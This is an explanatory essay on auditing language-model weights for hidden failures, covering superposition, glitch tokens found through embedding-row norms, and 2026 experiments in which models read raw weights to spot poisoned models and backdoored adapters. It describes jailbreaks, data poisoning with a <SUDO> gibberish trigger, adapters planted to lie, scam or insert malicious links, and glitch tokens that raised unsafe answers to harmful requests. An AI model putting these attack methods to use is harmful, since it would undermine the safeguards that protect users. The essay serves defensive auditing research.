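# Why reading a language model's weights does not yet reveal its undiscovered failures

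## Model weights, and what listing a model's failures would mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. The program code is short and much the same from one model to the next. The information a model has learned and the requests it refuses depend on a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments that improve the predictions, and afterwards they stay fixed. The weights and the code together determine how likely every possible output is for every possible input, including inputs nobody has tried.

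Developers design only the training process, which sets the weights, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research into how neural networks compute their answers. A developer can therefore have all of a model's weights, which completely describe its behaviour, and still not know where it fails. A failure mode is a class of inputs on which a model does something its developers meant to rule out. Jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its training taught it to refuse, are the best-known examples.

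### What a weight file contains

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a convenient example because anyone can download it. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.83 billion weights in a 60.8 GiB file. Like almost all current language models, it is a transformer, and a transformer's weights fall into four groups of tables: an embedding table, attention matrices, feed-forward matrices and an output matrix.

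Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For each token in the vocabulary, the embedding table has a row of numbers, called the token's embedding, that represents the token inside the model. Each position in the text has its own running list of numbers, which starts as the embedding of the token at that position. Every layer multiplies that list by some of its weights, computes a result from the product, and adds it back to the list. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these running lists as a shared channel, the residual stream.

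The attention matrices move information between positions. Some determine how much the current token draws on each earlier token, and others determine what information is carried over. The feed-forward matrices work on each position separately. One feeds a wide row of units, or neurons, each of which passes its input on or suppresses it, and another turns their outputs into a further addition to the running list. After the last layer, the output matrix converts the list into one score per vocabulary token. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

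In gpt-oss-120b, the feed-forward matrices hold 114.71 billion weights, about 98 per cent of the total. Attention accounts for 0.96 billion, and the embedding table and output matrix together account for 1.16 billion. The feed-forward weights are divided into separate blocks, and the model uses only a few blocks for any one token, so about 5.1 billion of the model's weights take part in a given step. An auditor therefore learns little from a test about the blocks that the model did not use during it.

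### A network small enough to read

Running a model produces a further set of numbers, the activations. They are the intermediate results for one particular input, and they change with the input, whereas the weights do not. A toy case makes the difference plain. Suppose a cold store has two thermometers, with readings *a* and *b*, and a small network is supposed to output how far they disagree. It has two inputs, two hidden units and six weights:

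- first unit = max(0, 1·*a* − 1·*b*)
- second unit = max(0, −1·*a* + 1·*b*)
- output = 1·(first unit) + 1·(second unit)

The operation max(0, …), called a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With readings of 4.0 and 6.5 degrees, the units take the values 0 and 2.5, and the output is 2.5. Swapping the readings swaps the unit values, and the output is still 2.5. Those unit values are activations. The six coefficients, all 1 or −1, are the weights, and anyone can read them as a rule to subtract the cooler thermometer's reading from the warmer one's. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found pairs of units like these when they trained small networks to compute absolute values.

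Now suppose that training had left the last weight at 0 instead of 1. The output would then be zero whenever the second thermometer is warmer. A reader of the weights can state exactly when this failure occurs without testing any temperatures. After correcting the weight, the same reader can also prove, in two lines of algebra, that no other failure exists among the infinitely many possible inputs. The proof checks two cases, *a* at least as large as *b* and *a* smaller than *b*, and the rule gives the right answer in both.

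Something similar has worked on real but very small language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues trained transformers with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers. They multiplied the models' weight matrices together to get two large tables, indexed by tokens, for each attention head (one of several units that work side by side in the layer). One table shows how strongly the current token attends to an earlier token. The other shows how attending to that earlier token changes the odds of each next token. Together, the tables give rules of the form "if *keep* came earlier and the current word is *in*, make *mind* more likely".

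They also contain mistakes. The head stores the link from *keep* to *in* and *at* in one table, and the link from *keep* to *mind* and *bay* in the other. A head that raises the odds of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the odds of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors when they looked through the expanded tables. The errors are trivial, but nobody planted them, and the researchers found both the errors and their cause in the weights. Even here, size was a problem. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such table has some 2.5 billion entries. The researchers compare their understanding of the model to understanding a large database. No mystery remains about how it works, but it contains far too much for anyone to keep in mind.

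### Why the reading breaks down at scale

The one-layer models were readable partly because they had no feed-forward layers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues report much less success with models that do. Feed-forward layers hold 98 per cent of the weights in gpt-oss-120b. Their units are nonlinear, meaning that each is on or off depending on the input, and the rule the network follows changes with the pattern of on and off units. The thermometer network needs only two cases, but a layer of 300 such units allows up to 2^300 patterns, roughly 10^90, which is too many to go through one by one.

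A further obstacle is that a single unit seldom represents only one feature. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, such as "this passage is in French". It is usually represented as a direction among the model's activations, which is a fixed mixture of many units. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates this with networks that have to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks represented only the two most important features when features were often present, but represented more, with some interference, when features were rare.

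If five features are represented by directions spread evenly over a plane, neighbouring directions lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers on each of its two neighbours at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees). A threshold can filter out a false signal of that size. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are active at full strength, their false signals add up to about 0.62, which may pass the threshold, and testing the features one at a time would not reveal this error.

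A connection between two features may therefore be part of what the model learned to do or a by-product of crowding. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these by-products interference weights and regard them as a central issue in moving from explaining one example to describing the model in general. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* starts from the hope of reading a network like a computer program, but says superposition prevents reading the weights directly in this way, because what a neuron contributes depends on the context. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, however, it remains unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally true or merely useful.

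Depth adds a further difficulty. In a model with two attention layers, the second layer's attention can depend on what the first wrote to the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found that such models behave less like look-up tables and more like a program running an algorithm. The model gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. A signal can pass through or bypass each of these 72 blocks, so there are 2^72, or about 5 × 10^21, routes from embedding to output, not counting the computation inside each block. The blocks are also not natural units of meaning; the *Open Problems* review cites evidence that some representations spread over several attention heads or several layers.

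Some parts of a model matter more than others for a given output. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, looked for the smallest part of a model that reproduces its full output, and found that a small part, mostly from the early layers, can reproduce the most likely next tokens. This result is of limited help in finding rare misbehaviour, which may well depend on less likely tokens.

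One way around these problems is to train models that are easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained so that most of their weights are zero. The circuits for simple tasks (the parts of the model sufficient to perform them) were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of comparable quality. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many single weights can be explained on their own in such models, but not in ordinary dense ones. This approach doesn't help an auditor who is given an ordinary model.

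For models that already exist, the most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate small network. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text, record the activations at some point inside it, and train the autoencoder to reconstruct them as weighted sums of directions from a large learned list, with a penalty for using many directions at once. If this works, a person can name what each direction stands for after looking at the texts that activate it, though how much of a model such lists cover is in dispute. The list also depends on the text used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on general text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats have one. The method breaks down the activations that pass between the model's mechanisms, so the mechanisms themselves, which are in the weights, still need a separate analysis.

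### Four tasks, from one suspicion to a clean bill

"Finding a model's failures" can mean several things, some much harder than others. The easiest is to confirm a failure that somebody already suspects. For example, a user reports that a certain prompt gets past the model's refusals, and an auditor runs the prompt. If the model misbehaves, the failure is confirmed, but a single good response doesn't rule it out, because the software draws each output at random. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) took prompts that had produced no failure in five attempts and sampled them further, and some eventually failed. A score computed from the prompts' text helped to predict which ones. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4 per cent of the hidden failures of one model, Qwen, and 18.7 per cent of those of another, Gemma, compared with the 10 per cent expected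 by chance.

Finding one failure that nobody suspected is harder, but the search can stop at the first one found. People keep finding such failures, including new jailbreaks, both by hand and with automated search.

Listing all failures of a given kind also requires knowing when the search is complete and deciding what belongs on the list. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a system that searches for failures automatically, distinguishes a failure case (one input with a wrong output) from a failure mode (a recurring pattern across related inputs). Only a list of modes would be worth reading. The thermometer network has one failure mode ("the second thermometer is warmer") but infinitely many failure cases.

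The hardest task is to show that no failures remain, because this means ruling out kinds of failure that nobody has thought to describe. A list of one kind of failure, such as phrases that switch off refusals, at least comes with a criterion for checking each candidate.

Testing can do the first two jobs but cannot finish the last two, because there are too many possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10^5)^20 = 10^100 prompts of exactly 20 tokens, which is about one longish sentence. Real vocabularies give similar totals. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a paper on planted triggers, uses a model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens for most of its experiments, and its largest model has a vocabulary of 151,665. These give about 10^94 and 10^104 prompts. A machine that had tried a trillion prompts a second since the beginning of the universe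 would have tried fewer than 10^30.

Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but leaving those out would still leave too many to test. If only ten continuations were plausible at each position, 10^20 prompts would remain, and a machine testing a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. Jailbreaks can also be gibberish, and real prompts often run to thousands of tokens.

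Sampling gives weaker assurance. If a million randomly drawn prompts produce no failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on prompts of that sort is below about three in a million. A service that receives a billion such prompts a day could still have about 3,000 failures daily, and the estimate does not cover attackers, who do not draw their prompts at random. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) acknowledges that red teaming, the deliberate search for harmful outputs, finds many weaknesses but cannot guarantee complete coverage.

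A general statement about the mechanism could complete the list of failures, as with the thermometers. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes the hope that someone who could list every feature in a language model could make claims about all of them, and might also catch "unknown unknowns", problems that no one had thought to test for. The paper also notes that a model that represents the world will need some representation of deception, for example to follow a crime novel. One would therefore have to show that no "deception" feature takes part in certain circuits, rather than that no such feature exists, and this requires knowing the circuits as well as the features.

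The *Open Problems* review discusses this idea under the name "enumerative safety" and gives the example of a model with no mechanism related to bioweapons. Formal verification would go further by proving mathematically that a model behaves acceptably on every input in a given range. The review considers this well beyond current methods for large general models. It cites only a proof of accuracy bounds for a one-layer transformer trained on an artificial task, which was achieved "with great difficulty".

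### What three kinds of audit can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where auditors can only send inputs and study the outputs, from white-box access, where they can also inspect the weights and activations and retrain the model. Auditors with white-box access can study the model as it runs or study the weights file without running it, which makes three kinds of audit in all.

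A behavioural audit tests a model only through its inputs and outputs. Its great advantage is that the results need no interpretation, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. But the results hold only for the inputs tried. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors have to guess which inputs are relevant because there are so many possible ones, and that such methods have therefore been unreliable at detecting jailbreaks and backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone planted during training and that appears only in response to a chosen input, called the trigger.

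In an activation-level audit, the auditor inspects a model's activations while the model processes inputs. This can reveal much that the output hides, such as a fact that the model represents but leaves out of its answer. Sparse autoencoders are tools for this kind of audit. But the auditor still has to choose the inputs, and a backdoor may leave no trace in the activations if none of those inputs contains its trigger.

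A weight-level audit inspects the stored weights, with or without calculation on them, and does not run the model on any input. It is the only kind of audit that covers the dormant parts of a model from the start, and it does not require the auditor to guess a trigger. The auditor also avoids running suspect software, an advantage that *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* emphasizes. But the auditor has to infer behaviour from numbers alone, and the results so far are mixed. The method in that paper can often pick out one of the trigger's own tokens from the whole vocabulary, but an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave leading language models the weights of small models as plain text, and the leading models could often tell which small model was suspicious but not what it did.

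False alarms are also a problem. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model to read the weights of toy models and report backdoors. At the setting that catches 94 per cent of the backdoored models, it also flags 20 per cent of the clean ones. An auditor who checked 1,000 models, ten of them backdoored, would get about nine correct alarms and 198 false ones.

Weights are hard to interpret partly because the file doesn't indicate what most of them do, such as a given number in a feed-forward matrix. The embedding table is the easiest place in the file to look for something wrong, because each row belongs to one known token and no layer has yet mixed that row with anything else.

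## Broken tokens found in the embedding table

Most embedding tables contain some rows for tokens that hardly ever appeared in training. Training left these rows near their starting values or shrank them towards zero, so they hold almost no information about their tokens. When such a token appears in a prompt, the model may replace it with an unrelated word or produce nonsense, so many people call these glitch tokens. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) call them under-trained tokens and show that an auditor can find most of them by computing one number for each row. This is the clearest success of weight inspection so far.

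### An accidental discovery

*SolidGoldMagikarp II* describes how Rumbelow and Watkins discovered the broken tokens by accident in January 2023, while sorting the embeddings of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, into groups of similar tokens. To see what a group had in common, they looked up the token nearest its centre, as explained in their first post, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. The same peculiar tokens, those closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings, came up for one group after another. The most famous is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. In GPT-2 and GPT-3 these tokens caused previously undocumented failures. According to the first post's abstract, many of them also made GPT-3's answers vary at a setting where the software always picks the highest-scoring token and the answer should stay the same.

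Such tokens exist because developers build the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, separately from the model and often from different text. Nearly all current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, joins a frequent pair of neighbours into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text gets its own token even if the model's training text hardly contains it. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to one document that repeated a very long variable name. Joining also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary includes both the username "TheNitromeFan" and the fragment "TheNitrome", but the tokenizer turns the full username into the longer token, so the shorter one rarely appears in the model's input.

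*Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* counts how often each GPT-2 token occurs in a sample of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The rarest tokens largely matched the known glitch tokens. A comment on the first SolidGoldMagikarp post suggests that rare tokens cause failures because the mechanism a model learns for copying words from its prompt does not work for tokens it never had to copy in training.

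### From a row of numbers to a ranking

Land and Bartolo's main indicator is the length of a token's row in the embedding table, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A training step gives a token's row no useful correction if the token does not occur in that step's text. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, so a row that receives no other updates drifts towards zero. Without weight decay, the row stays at its starting value, which is usually small as well. In both cases, an unusually short row may mean that the token rarely or never appeared in training.

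This does not work for models that use a single table both to read tokens and to score them as predictions, an arrangement called tied embeddings. Every training step changes all the output rows, because the model has to lower the scores of all the tokens that did not come next. A token that never comes next is only ever pushed down, and the push is similar for all such tokens, so their rows end up pointing in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of some tokens that are known to be unused, such as placeholders reserved for later, and call the result *u*. They then compute each row's cosine distance from it:

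distance = 1 − (row · *u*) / (length of row × length of *u*)

The distance is 0 for a row that points the same way as *u* and 1 for a row at right angles to it. For example, if *u* is (−3, −4), a row of (−4, −3) has a distance of 1 − 24/25 = 0.04 and is a suspect, while a row of (4, −3) has a distance of 1 and is not.

Neither indicator has a natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo rank the vocabulary and test the most suspicious 2 per cent by prompting the model. They leave out tokens that the tokenizer can never produce from text and tokens that contain only part of a character, because neither kind can be put in an automatically written prompt.

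The test uses three prompts that make repeating the token almost inevitable. The first shows a long series of inputs and outputs from a device that copies whatever it receives. The second shows an assistant that begins each explanation of a phrase by repeating the phrase. The third is the token several times in a row. The model generates three tokens after each prompt, and Land and Bartolo record the highest probability it gives to the token being tested at any point. If that is below 1 per cent, they count the token as confirmed.

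A made-up vocabulary of six tokens, with three numbers per row, illustrates the procedure for a model with separate input and output tables. The auditor ranks the rows by length and tests the three shortest.

| Token | Row | Length | Highest probability in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| xqUserTmp | (0.01, 0.02, −0.02) | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| TheNitr | (0.03, −0.02, 0.06) | 0.07 | 0.4% |
| estuary | (0.3, −0.4, 0.2) | 0.54 | 97% |
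| harbour | (−0.8, 1.1, 0.4) | 1.42 | not tested |
| violin | (0.6, 0.9, −1.0) | 1.47 | not tested |
| the | (1.2, −0.5, 0.9) | 1.58 | not tested |

The test confirms two tokens and clears "estuary", a rare word that the model has nevertheless learned.

### How well the ranking predicts failure

The developers of OLMo v1.7 provided counts of how often each token occurs in the training data, so Land and Bartolo could check their indicators directly. All the indicators correlated strongly with these counts, for common tokens as well as rare ones. They also ran the prompting test on all 49,575 eligible tokens, and 191 failed. The 993 tokens at the top of the ranking, 2 per cent of those tested, included 175 of the failures (92 per cent) and missed 16. A random 993 would have included about four. Most of the 993 candidates passed the test, so a short row is a reason to test a token but does not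 prove that it is faulty.

Land and Bartolo's main results cover 24 models, all of which had confirmed broken tokens. Typically 5 to 50 per cent of the candidates failed the test, or 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary. The results ranged from 6 confirmed tokens among 1,280 candidates in Jamba to 2,450 among 2,966 in Qwen1.5 32B. When more than four fifths of the candidates fail, the 2 per cent cut-off has probably left out other broken tokens.

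The differences between models fit the explanation that tokens break when the tokenizer and the model are trained on different text. GPT-J reuses GPT-2's tokenizer but learned from other data, and it had 200 confirmed broken tokens, compared with 49 for the medium-sized GPT-2. GPT-NeoX, whose developers used one dataset for both the tokenizer and the model, had 10. All three models had almost the same number of candidate tokens. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed as broken in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

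A list of broken tokens from one model can also help find them in another whose weights are secret. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, and several open models had reused the one used by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When Land and Bartolo tried tokens that had failed in those open models, every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them.

The test sets a strict standard for calling a token broken, so some tokens pass it and still cause errors in normal use. Conversely, a token that appears only as input, such as a start-of-text marker, can fail the test although the model has learned it well. The study also covers only tokenizers based on byte-pair encoding. Another detector, GlitchHunter, uses the clustering that Rumbelow and Watkins came across. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced GlitchHunter, reports precision of up to 99.44 per cent but average recall of 63.20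 per cent on eight models, so on average the detector missed more than a third of the glitch tokens.

### Glitch tokens in current models

Current models still have broken tokens. Willison (2025) pointed to an exploration of DeepSeek-V3 and R1 that found a number of them just by asking the models to repeat one token at a time. The token " Nameeee" sometimes came back as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression.

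In the broadest recent study, *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Qwen3.8-27B failed to repeat 16,884 of its 248,320 tokens (6.8 per cent), and Gemma-4-31B failed on 21,740 of 262,144 (8.3 per cent). These shares are much higher than Land and Bartolo's, but they do not show that the problem has grown, because the two studies define faulty tokens differently. Tang and colleagues count a token as faulty if the model does not reproduce it exactly in a single attempt, while Land and Bartolo require its probability to stay below 1 per cent after heavy prompting. Tang and colleagues also did not look for the faults in the weights, so their counts do not show how many of these tokens an embedding indicator would have found.

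Their repair does help to locate the fault. It replaces a glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text, such as two well-trained halves of a word, without changing the model. On average this fixed 85 per cent of the glitch tokens. The models could evidently handle most of the strings, and failed because of the particular tokens that represented them.

The faults also matter for safety. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4 per cent of them. With the repair in place, the figure fell to 6.1 per cent. An auditor who finds glitch tokens in the embedding table has found tokens that could be used in jailbreaks, but not the jailbreaks themselves.

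The simplest version of the indicator gives a mixed result for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, plotted the lengths of the embedding rows and found about 936 that were far shorter than the rest, roughly 0.5 per cent of the 201,088 tokens given in OpenAI's model card. Almost all of them were reserved tokens or single bytes, which an ordinary user is unlikely to type. But many junk phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites had some of the longest rows among the tokens outside the basic Latin character set. Finke asked OpenAI's models to translate 50 of these long-row Chinese tokens and name their language, and the models did not recognize many of them. An auditor who checked tokens in order from shortest row to longest would have reached these near the end.

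Finke does not know why their rows are long. A commenter on his post objects that many things affect row length, and that the argument from weight decay depends on training details OpenAI may not have disclosed. Land and Bartolo had a milder version of this problem, because using even this simple indicator requires some knowledge of how the developers trained the model. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay on its embeddings, so they had to rely on the output matrix instead.

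The open weights were still useful for studying a closed model, because GPT-5 uses the same basic vocabulary. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat one of the glitch tokens, the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

### Three conditions for reading a failure from the weights

The method works because under-trained tokens meet three conditions. First, each row of the table belongs to one known input, so an auditor who finds a strange row knows which token to try. Second, the fault leaves a simple numerical mark that the auditor can predict from the way training works, before seeing any failure. Third, the auditor can separate real faults from false alarms with a quick test that has an obvious right answer, the token itself.

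The list of candidates is also short. Land and Bartolo could test nearly all of OLMo's vocabulary, and Tang and colleagues tested the full vocabularies of ten models. Reading the weights reduced the work of finding broken tokens about fiftyfold, but the search could also have been completed by testing alone. That isn't possible for failures that depend on combinations of tokens, because there are far too many combinations to test.

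Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a strange fault that involves ordinary tokens. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* reports that the words "see the below", followed by a dash on a new line, drew bizarre replies, as if the model were continuing an unfinished prompt instead of answering it. In July 2026, *I sent Claude Opus 5 “-*, a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, reported 649 trials with similar strings of punctuation. Tang and colleagues cite the Opus 5 case as an example of glitch tokens, but "see", "the", "below" and a dash are among the most common tokens. Their embedding rows have had plenty of training, so an auditor with access to the weights would have no reason to expect them to be short.

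A jailbreak made of ordinary words, such as a forbidden request presented as a scene in a play, has no row of its own in the embedding table, and the rows for its individual words also serve countless harmless prompts. Under-trained tokens leave a numerical trace because certain weights received almost no useful updates. The weights that process a jailbreak were updated throughout training, and nobody has worked out what pattern in them would distinguish a model that is vulnerable to the jailbreak from one that is not.

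Only the easy test carries over to jailbreaks, and it works less well there. Anyone can run a suspected jailbreak and read the answer, but deciding whether the answer is harmful takes judgement. Tang and colleagues used another language model as the judge, and it agreed with human raters 93 per cent of the time. The test is also of little use without a list of candidates, and the embedding table cannot supply one for ordinary words unless something else has marked their rows, as poisoned training sometimes does.

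## Language models that read raw weights to find a poisoned model

Poisoned training can change embedding rows that ordinary training would have left unchanged. In the most direct test of a weight-level audit so far, in November 2026, a language model found such changes by reading the weights of two small models as plain text.

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came up with the idea of using a language model as the reader. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, they gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a list of 17,253 numbers from a network and no tools, and asked which game the network played. Astra correctly answered Breakout, an arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and put its confidence at 99 per cent. The uses they proposed included "auditing without evaluation", in which language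 models would find hidden problems or capabilities in a network without anyone running it.

The team did not try this on backdoors, and its experiments differ in what they allowed Astra to do. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, sorted the experiments in a table the next day. Astra had only the raw weights when it named four games and three shapes, but it wrote Python programs to analyse a larger network, a text-predicting transformer of 7.2 million weights. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, praises the team for releasing its complete logs but objects that some of the eight experiments rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems. In one experiment, which comes close to a safety audit, Astra had to tell which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with its user. According to Ahmed (2026), in *Can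 an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Astra failed with the weights alone and succeeded once it could inspect the models' attention patterns, which are activations.

Astra's methods were not always new. In the 7.2-million-weight transformer, it multiplied weight matrices to find the heads that copy earlier text, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had done, although nobody had mentioned their work to it. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez says such abilities probably emerged only because Astra had trained on earlier human experiments. If he is right, a language model may be fast and persistent at finding the kinds of failure that people already know how to find, but much less useful for finding others.

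### Choosing between a clean and a poisoned model

The day after the MIT post appeared, a team at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain began a three-day attempt to replicate and extend it. Their working note, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, includes an audit of language models from their weights alone.

The team trained small models of 190 million weights, using the design of the open Olmo 3 family. The poisoned documents trained a model to produce gibberish whenever <SUDO> appeared in its input, an attack that takes a small and nearly constant number of documents whatever the model's size. The team made one poisoned model by including these documents throughout training, and another by giving the clean model a little extra training on poisoned examples. In each trial, Astra received a folder with the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one as text. The researchers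 told it that one was poisoned and asked which. Astra could read and write files but not run code.

Harder trials used adapters, small sets of extra weights that alter a model's behaviour. The team trained four for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. Two harmless ones made the model explain things as if to a child or help gloomily and reluctantly, and two malicious ones made it lie constantly or run a scam. The auditor received the base model with two adapters and had to pick the malicious one. In the last set of trials, one adapter was harmless and the other contained a backdoor that made the model either insert malicious links or refuse all help.

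Besides Astra, the team tried Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model with open weights, as the auditor.

| What the auditor had to tell apart | Astra correct | Qwen3.8-27B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model and one poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
| Clean model and one poisoned afterwards | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| Harmless and malicious adapters | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Harmless and backdoored adapters | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two reasoning settings | no better than chance |

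Qwen's counts leave out the runs that reached a limit of 300 steps, four on the first task and eleven on the second.

Guessing would get ten out of ten about once in a thousand attempts, so Astra clearly detected some difference in the first pair. Guessing gets seven or more out of ten about 17 per cent of the time, and the Turing researchers do not treat that result as good evidence of skill. Guessing reaches 23 out of 32 only about 1 per cent of the time, but four adapters make only four pairs of a harmless and a malicious one, so the 32 trials repeat the same few comparisons. If Astra had recognized just one of the two malicious adapters, by some quirk, and guessed whenever the other came up, it would have averaged 24 correct answers, assuming the four pairs were equally common.

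The team also describes only one model poisoned in each way. Astra's perfect score over ten runs therefore shows that it is consistently right about this pair, but it doesn't show how often Astra would be right about other models.

No auditor found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour in any of these trials, including the 64 in which Astra examined a backdoored adapter.

### What gave the poisoned model away

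On the first pair, Astra cited the same evidence every time. A handful of special tokens that rarely appear in normal text, such as numbered placeholders, had embedding rows that looked trained in one model and freshly initialized in the other. Land and Bartolo search for undertrained rows, but here the trained rows were the suspicious ones.

Astra wrongly identified these tokens as the trigger. The attack's gibberish came from the whole vocabulary, including special tokens. During training, the model uses each token of the gibberish as input to predict the next, which changes the rows of tokens that would otherwise rarely appear. The Turing researchers explain that the traces therefore probably come from what the backdoor makes the model write, not from the trigger phrase.

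An attacker could easily avoid leaving this clue. A backdoor that produces gibberish made of common words would not change the placeholder rows, and one that inserts a link or refuses a request does not need rare tokens. Astra therefore succeeded on the first pair partly because of the attack the team chose.

On the second pair, Astra mostly pointed to the output weights for the end-of-text token and concluded, again wrongly, that someone had trained the model to stop early. These two models differ by small changes spread across all the weights, and Astra described them as "related checkpoints", meaning saved stages of the same training process. It could rarely say which came later.

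Reading weights as text is also slow. The Qwen runs that reached the limit had read about 10 million tokens. The two models together contain 380 million numbers, so even if each number were only one token, Qwen would have read less than 3 per cent of them. An auditor with so little time has to choose where to look, and the embedding table is an obvious place to start.

### Reading a game from the first layer

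The game networks have a part that is just as easy to read. Each network receives a board of 10 by 10 squares in five channels, which the prompt labels with names such as agent, moving objects and obstacles. The first layer connects these 500 inputs to 32 units, so it holds 16,000 of the network's 17,253 weights. Each of those 16,000 belongs to a known square and kind of object.

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, needed three lines of Python to turn this layer into a heatmap of weight size at each square. The paddle in Breakout appears as a horizontal line at the bottom, and the maze in Pac-Man is easy to recognize. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* explains that the pattern arises much as the short rows of under-trained tokens do. Where an object never appeared on a square, the weights stayed near their small starting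 values.

Astra still had to extract this pattern from a list of numbers without a calculator, and the Turing team confirmed that it can. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 trials, three for each of the four networks. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, which keeps the numbers but destroys their arrangement, both models' accuracy fell to chance.

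Weaker models show why the shuffled control is necessary. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the right game or shape in 11 of 28 trials, but it did about as well on shuffled weights (4 of 14). For shuffled game networks, it answered Pac-Man seven times out of eight, with a median confidence of 80 per cent. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reports a success with one of the MIT examples on a home computer. In the Turing team's trials, the same model was right in 50 of 132, compared with 17 of 116 on shuffled weights. The model does get some information from the weights, but one success is little evidence of how reliably it does so.

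To test whether Astra could read more than a game's layout, the team trained networks on three games that the MIT researchers had not used. The first was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing to do nothing for a turn. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it. In the second game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets. Astra described the descent, the moving hazards and the target on the bottom row, but it never identified the ship as the source of the hazards and called the game Frogger every time. The third was a shooting game in which the player stays in the middle row and the "up" and "down" actions fire shots. In one run of three, Astra inferred that actions with such strong weights must do something other than move the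 player, and suggested shooting, at 64 per cent confidence. In the other two runs, it described the targets as things to catch.

Astra mostly missed what the network does in a given situation, which is what an auditor needs to know. The first layer directly records the layout of the board, but the effect of an action depends on how the layers work together and on rules of the game that are not in the network.

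Ahmed found a comparable gap in image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 their weights as text, with no tools and no class names. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Claude identified the dataset and noticed that the output weights separate the four vehicle classes from the six animal classes. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicle classes moved to new positions. Claude found the group again at its new positions, but it named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order, and every class pair it interpreted was wrong.

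Astra also wrongly named CIFAR-10 as the training data for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food, and it mistook a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy for a classifier of animal photos. Even when the weights were shuffled, its best guess was CIFAR-10, at 45 per cent confidence. These are mostly single runs with one model, but they suggest a danger for audits: a language model may find a real pattern in the weights and then explain it with the most familiar story that fits, as Astra did with the supposed trigger and with the model that supposedly stopped early.

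### Networks that a language model wrote itself
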